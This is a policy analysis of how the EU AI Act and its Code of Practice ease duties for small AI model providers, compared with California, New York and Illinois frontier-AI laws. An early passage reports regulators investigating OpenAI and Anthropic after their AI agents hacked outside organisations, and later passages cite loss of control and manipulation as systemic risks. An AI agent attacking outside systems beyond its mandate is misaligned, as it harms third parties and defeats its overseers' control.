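More than 30 companies received the requests for information of 24 August, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Code has only 21 full signatories, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so some recipients were probably small.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that the AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendment, companies do not have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such exception, and providers "shall supply the information requested". A small provider should not treat a reply as optional unless the letter says so.

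The Commission has since concentrated on the largest developers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) says both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but the AI Office found them insufficient, though Constantin had not independently verified the report.

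Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The answer also matters to start-ups, since some spend years developing a model before releasing anything.

The news site Forkast counted no fines in the first 32 days of enforcement, and there is no sign that the Commission has fined a model provider since.

The Commission does not appear to have published a policy on small providers of general-purpose AI models. It says it will begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. The Commission's answer describes this as an approach to providers of the most advanced models and doesn't mention their size. A small company with a systemic-risk model can therefore expect a dialogue before a fine, as can a large company such as Google.

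Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In practice, this would leave most small providers alone, but not a 60-person company whose model was among the most capable.

Small companies can also benefit from enforcement against others. Since the end of July, businesses that build on a general-purpose model have been able to use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they think the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. If a complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant comment before deciding to close the proceedings. A start-up that sells its own model could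 also face a complaint from a customer.

### Support in practice

Most official support is information. The Commission runs the AI Act Service Desk, whose website collects guidelines, webinars and details of national authorities. The AI Office has published answers to questions from webinars and consultations, as described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This information, along with the documentation form and the training-data template, can save a small company some legal fees for complying with Article 53.

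A help desk is much less useful for Article 55, because it cannot test a company's model. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce where signatories can discuss how to apply the Code. This lets them learn how others interpret a measure, although a company of 20 people may struggle to spare someone for the meetings.

The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox with priority access for SMEs and SMCs. The sandbox is for AI systems under the Office's supervision, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and does not replace the model's safety evaluation.

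The Code's offer of possible help with outside evaluators may be the most valuable support for a small company with a systemic-risk model. But there is no public sign of a register of evaluators, a budget for them, or a procedure for applying for help.

The Commission may create a standing list of experts for its own evaluations. If the list were public, a start-up could use it to find evaluators. However, the Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with a provider in the previous 12 months, so an expert who tested the start-up's model might be unsuitable to evaluate it for the Commission later, and there are already few experts.

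A small company may also hesitate to ask for help. The AI Office both explains and enforces the rules, so a company that admits it cannot find a qualified evaluator is telling its regulator about a possible breach. The Office could reduce this problem by stating how it will use the information in support requests.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

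The two teams together have 72 people, or about two for each company that received a request in August. They also have new work on AI systems, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases alone could occupy many of the technical specialists. Detailed help for small providers would have to compete with this work for staff time.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Forkast reported that the Office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with a deadline of 8 September. The two figures may overlap.

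Recital 29 of the 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Office needs more powers and resources.

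## Whether relief for small providers conflicts with risk-based duties

Relief for small providers conflicts with risk-based duties when a small company has a dangerous model. The conflict comes mainly from two concessions in the Code, which allow small providers to write a shorter Model Report and to have the same executive run research and monitor its risks. How serious the conflict is depends on how closely a company's size is related to the harm its model could cause.

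### Harm and paperwork

If a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the number of victims doesn't depend on how many people the developer employs. On this view, a company with 60 employees should have the same duties as Google, and any relief makes people less safe.

One reply is that the Code relaxes only paperwork and organisational requirements, not testing, safeguards or security, so the relief doesn't make it easier to use a model to produce a nerve agent.

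Relief for small providers mostly reduces paperwork rather than safety, but the Code does not treat the two as separate. The glossary of its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, counts "governance mitigations" as systemic risk mitigations. These cover Frameworks, Model Reports, the allocation of responsibility, incident reports and records. For small companies, the chapter relaxes the requirements on Model Reports and the allocation of responsibility. Counting these as mitigations makes sense, since people who have to explain to a sceptical reader why a model is safe often find flaws in their own argument. The relief therefore removes some protection, and how much depends on the concession.

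### The shorter Model Report

The AI Office uses Model Reports to check whether a company was right to release a model, and it is less likely to spot a mistaken release when the report has less detail. Suppose the 60-person company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks but leaves out how many tokens it allowed per attempt. AISI's tests showed that a model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a large one. A reader who saw only the score would find it reassuring, even if the budget was too small for the result to mean much.

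The company still has to keep detailed records and hand them over on request, and the AI Office can ask for more samples of test outputs than the report contains. But the Office has to know what to ask for. The report is due only when the model reaches the market, so the Office, which is short of staff, will usually ask its questions after the release.

Missing detail should at least not count in the company's favour. Recital (g) of the chapter recognises the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Mougan and colleagues treat the same principle as a reason to keep testing until confidence in the risk estimate is adequate. If a short report leaves the AI Office unsure, the company should have to supply more detail.

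Small companies could list what they shortened, with one line on what each full record contains. That would take perhaps an afternoon, and the AI Office would know where to look.

### One executive with two jobs

An executive who runs research usually wants the model to launch, so large companies have good reason to have somebody else monitor the risks.

Even in a small company, a separate risk officer has time for the work and would have to answer personally for a warning that nobody followed up. Separating the role may add little independence, because everyone at a start-up with one product depends on the launch, and the risk officer may also own shares and report to the founder. The board and the outside evaluators provide some check in any case.

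Small companies also differ greatly in how easily they can afford separation. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, as assumed earlier, another executive would cost the 60-person company about 0.03% of its €1.5 billion. At a company of nine people with modest savings, that salary could be a serious burden, and the new executive would be a tenth of the staff.

The AI Office may already be able to insist on a separate monitor, because the presumption of compliance covers only arrangements that suit the model's risks. Measure 8.3 also lists "sufficient independence of staff" who assess risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture, with no exception for small companies. The AI Office has good reason to use both provisions when the model is a leading one.

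### Thin staffing as a source of risk

Some of the Code's text suggests that small companies should sometimes face more scrutiny than large ones. Appendix 1.3 lists vulnerability to theft and a "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" among possible sources of systemic risk. By the Code's logic, a company with weak security therefore has a riskier model that needs closer assessment.

Good security is harder to staff at a small company. Under the chapter, a security team should watch for signs of intrusion and respond in time. The chapter does not specify cover at all hours, but intrusions can happen at night. Allowing for holidays, keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees, or 8% of the staff at a company of 60.

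Small companies have some advantages too. The chapter is meant to limit how many people have direct access to a model's weights, which is easier with a small staff. A large company may have hundreds of engineers with access, as well as complicated older systems. A start-up can also buy security services from specialist firms.

Headcount is a poor reason to relax or tighten the security rules. The AI Office can assess a provider's security directly. A small company should fix weak protection, but its size doesn't matter if the protection is good.

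### Splitting up or staying small

Size-based relief could encourage companies to split up, or to stop growing just below a limit. Qualifying by splitting up is difficult because linked companies count together, so a founder would gain nothing by moving a risky project into a subsidiary. An independent company would count separately, but the founder would have to give up a lot of control to create one.

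Companies also gain little by staying small. If the relief lets a company do without a chief risk officer, a head of internal audit and one auditor, at $400,000 each, it saves $1.2 million a year. A company that outgrows the relief through its sales already has a turnover of more than €150 million, so it would be foolish to turn away customers to save less than 1% of that. Letting small companies skip safety tests would make the incentive to stay small much stronger, which is another reason to require those tests.

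Companies may stay small for reasons unrelated to the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, are already widely used to produce software and conduct business. A developer that uses agents for much of its programming needs fewer programmers. If that continues, more of the most capable models could come from companies that qualify as SMEs or SMCs, and relief meant for exceptional cases could cover a substantial share of those models.

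### Fixed costs and competition

The best argument for treating small providers differently is that a safety assessment costs them roughly as much as it costs large ones. The earlier budget of $2.3 million is negligible for Google, but it is about a tenth of what a start-up with €20 million has. Identical duties therefore favour large companies and could leave advanced AI to a handful of them.

A rule that pushed small developers out of the market could add to a risk that the Code tries to control. Appendix 1.1 lists "concentration of power" among the examples that signatories must consider when they identify systemic risks.

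The Code's relief does little to reduce the costs on which this argument depends. It saves some writing and a few management posts, but most of the $2.3 million goes on tests and outside evaluators. The argument justifies helping small companies pay for assessments, but not accepting weaker ones, since the public needs to know whether a model is dangerous regardless of what its provider can afford. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency charges small drug companies lower fees, but they still have to run clinical trials.

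### Small companies with few users

A small company may have fewer users, so its model may do less harm. Under Appendix 1.2 of the chapter, a systemic risk can be "reach-dependent", meaning it increases as more people use the model. It can also have "asymmetric impact", meaning a few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

The table compares a model with 100,000 users and a model with 100 million. The rates are invented.

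| Harm | 100,000 users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| People misled, if the model misleads 1 user in 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Would-be attackers, if 1 user in a million is one | 0.1 | 100 |
| Would-be attackers, if 100 people try every capable model | 100 | 100 |

The argument works well for a harm like misinformation, where a thousandth of the users means roughly a thousandth of the harm. It would also work for weapons if attackers were spread evenly among users, as in the middle row. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can try several models and continue with whichever refuses least. The small company's model then attracts as many attackers as the large company's, or more if its safeguards are weaker.

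Having few users therefore does little to reduce the four risks that every signatory must assess. One capable person could misuse a model to develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out a serious cyberattack. A company can lose control of a model before it has any customers. Harmful manipulation depends partly on reach, but the Code's definition covers the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, and a single conversation can be enough to manipulate a minister.

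User numbers also have little to do with staff numbers. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. A model can reach many people through other companies' products, and the Code counts those end users. If a company publishes its model's weights, it can no longer limit who uses the model or even find out who does.

A model's reach is part of its risk. Mougan and colleagues include the number of potential users among the early signs of how risky a model is, and they consider the provider's capacity separately. A small company with few users can argue that low reach makes its model less risky, but so can Google if it releases a model to a few hundred customers. Neither needs relief based on size to make that argument.

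### Which clause prevails in the Act

A Model Report arguably falls under both the risk clause in Article 56(2)(d) and the size clause in Article 56(5), and the Act does not state which one prevails.

A small company could argue that Article 56(5) should govern how much a report contains because it is the more specific rule on reporting. It could also argue that if risk always determined how detailed a report must be, the clause on size would have no effect on providers of systemic-risk models.

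Article 56(2)(d) is better read as limiting Article 56(5), because a code can then satisfy both. The risk sets the minimum that a provider must give the regulator. Above that minimum, a small company can write less, use a simpler format or send progress reports less often, so its size still makes a difference. Under the opposite reading, size could reduce the documentation of a dangerous model below what its risk requires, and the code would then breach Article 56(2)(d).

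The Code's recitals support the same conclusion. Recital (c) makes the level of detail depend on the risk, and recital (i) ties every commitment to the aim of assessing and mitigating that risk. Commitment 7 therefore allows a small company to shorten its report only if the AI Office can still judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. No court has yet ruled on this interpretation.

### Whether the Code has a minimum standard

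Article 17(2), which covers high-risk AI systems, lets providers adapt their quality management to their size but keeps the required level of protection. It would be difficult to read the same minimum into the Code by analogy, because Article 17(2) concerns different products and the legislators did not change Article 56(5) in 2026 while widening relief for small companies elsewhere. A company could argue that they would have added a minimum to Article 56(5) if they had wanted one.

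Recital 6 of the 2026 amendment helps only indirectly in deciding whether relief for small providers conflicts with risk-based duties. It safeguards the Act's level of protection, but it refers to the measures that the amendment extended, and a recital cannot create a duty.

Article 55 already sets a minimum that a voluntary code cannot lower, so the analogy isn't really necessary. Parts of the Code also set their own minimum. Measure 6.2, for example, allows substitute security measures only if they achieve the same objective. Commitments 7 and 8 have no equally clear sentence for small companies, so readers have to infer the limit.

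An inferred minimum is harder to enforce than a written one. The Commission can fine only providers that acted intentionally or negligently. A small company that left out an important detail could plausibly argue that it relied on Commitment 7, which expressly allows less detail. A written minimum would make that defence much harder to use.

### Three companies compared

The table applies the current rules to signatories in three cases. In one, a 60-person company has one of the most capable models on the market. In the other two, the 60-person company and a large company each have only a low-risk model, one that poses no more risk than an earlier, safe model. Both low-risk models pass the Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models for every risk.

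| Duty | 60 people, leading model | 60 people, low-risk model | Large company, low-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Normally required | Not required | Not required |
| Less detail in the Model Report | Allowed because of size | Allowed because of size, with support from low risk | No express permission, but recital (c) supports it |
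| Separate executive to monitor risk | Not normally required | Not required | Normally required |
| Internal audit function | Not normally required | Not required | Normally required |

The 60-person company with the leading model is the hard case. It has to do all the testing Google would, and it should, because its model could do as much harm. It can shorten the background sections of its report without much loss, but it should describe its dangerous-capability tests and its reasons for release as fully as a large company would. It should also appoint a separate risk monitor, which it can easily afford. The rest of the relief on management roles does little harm, because one board member can reasonably oversee risk in a company this size.

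Relief for small providers hardly conflicts with risk-based duties when the same company has only the low-risk model. Low risk removes the most expensive duties, and the company's small size then removes some administrative work, with little harm at stake. The company still has to find a suitable reference model, which may be the most difficult part. If it later releases a leading model alongside the low-risk one, its structure should suit the more dangerous of the two, because management roles apply to the whole company.

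A large company with a low-risk model has less testing to do than a small company with a leading model. The Code's most expensive duties therefore depend more on the model's risk than on the provider's size, as the Act requires.

The Code currently decides which management roles a provider needs mainly by the provider's size, not by the risk its model poses. A large company normally needs an internal audit function and a separate risk monitor even if its model poses little risk, while a small company can do without both even if its model is dangerous. An audit function makes some sense in a company of 5,000 people, because the board cannot see for itself what every team is doing. But the need for a separate monitor depends much more on what could go wrong if the head of research makes a bad decision.

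### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California and New York have gone much further than the EU in reducing duties for small developers. Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They reserve most duties for a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of companies under common control, so a majority-owned subsidiary of Google would count as large.

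California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. New York passed a different kind of law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but replaced most of it in March 2026 with rules close to California's. The amended version, available in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers is already open and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit in November.

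| Duty | Small frontier developer, California | Small frontier developer, New York from 2027 | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Same as for small developers |
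| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking these duties | None specified | None specified | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, in New York |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a company could write them up in a day. California also forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from retaliating against staff who report serious dangers if their job is to handle safety incidents. New York removed similar protections from its law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

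The penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers. A small developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under these clauses. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation.

If the 60-person company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in California, but not a large one, because it has no sales. It could release the model there without writing a safety framework or publishing an assessment of the model's risks. In the EU, the same company would have to evaluate the model, secure it and have a good reason to consider its risks acceptable.

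California's legislators knew about this gap. One finding in SB 53 states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares small companies at the frontier, which can include a start-up that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before earning anything. Another finding says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach", aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

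SB 53 includes a way to correct this. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, partly so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with €1.5 billion in cash fits that description.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

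### Changing the form but not the protection

The easiest reform in the EU would be to add the missing minimum to the Code. Commitment 7 could let small companies shorten a Model Report as long as the AI Office can still judge from it whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 could let one person both run research and monitor risk, but only until the company's model reaches a specified level of danger. Neither change would need new legislation. The experts who chaired the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, so mid-2027 would be a natural time to make both changes.

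Small companies should get clearer guidance in return, which would not weaken protection for the public. The templates and examples that ACT | The App Association asked for would be a good start. The AI Office could also publish a sample Model Report for a fictional 60-person company to show how much detail is enough. This would make compliance easier but would not reduce the cost of testing.

### Public help with testing

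Public money could reduce what providers pay for testing without reducing how much testing is done. If the EU paid the full $2.3 million per model for ten models a year, it would spend $23 million annually. Sharing test environments between companies would lower that cost. Publicly paid evaluators would also be more independent than those hoping for another contract from the company they evaluate.

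Expertise may be harder to find than money. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments currently struggle to provide the deep technical expertise and costly institutions needed to govern AI agents.

A subsidy would also need conditions, or it would reward start-ups for spending all their money on computing and leaving taxpayers to fund the safety tests. The EU could require companies to apply before the main training run and submit a budget showing what they can pay. The company with €1.5 billion would then get an introduction to qualified evaluators and pay their fees itself.

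### Measuring size by spending on computing

New York's original law measured size by computing costs. According to Cooley, it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. At the rates used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a start-up that trained one model on that scale would have counted as large even if it had sold nothing, whereas the amended law would treat it as small.

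Computing costs are a much better guide than headcount to whether a company can afford safety tests. A company also knows them in advance, and an outsider can check them. California's review must consider both qualities when recommending definitions. Total research spending is less reliable, because a company can often choose whether to record an engineer's salary as research or as product development.

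A spending test would need regular updates to its limit, because the cost of a given amount of computing falls over time. A company that owns its chips would have to estimate the value of their use. An efficient developer could also train a dangerous model while staying under the limit, which is tolerable only if the limit affects administrative requirements and not testing.

The Code has to use the Act's definition of an SME, but it could attach a condition to each concession. For example, it could limit the relaxed rules on management roles to SMEs and SMCs that spent less than €50 million on computing in the previous year.

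### Triggers based on the company

The EU imposes systemic-risk duties on a provider because of its model. A law could instead impose them on companies that meet a company-level test, such as total spending on AI development, and then cover everything those companies do. This would suit duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security, incident reporting and the independence of risk staff, which change little from one model to the next. A company would also not have to work out its status again after every training run.

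Requiring safety tests based only on a company's size would work badly. A developer below the limit could release the most dangerous model on the market without assessing it, while one above the limit might have to assess every minor release. California and New York reduce the burden of minor releases by applying their rules only when a frontier model is also involved, but their revenue test still leaves out small companies with dangerous models.

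A better rule would base the required tests, safeguards and evidence on the model's risk, as Article 55 does now. It would base the required complexity of committees and audit functions on the company's resources, with a minimum for dangerous models. For the 60-person company, the main change from the current Code would be a separate executive to monitor risk, costing about $400,000 a year.
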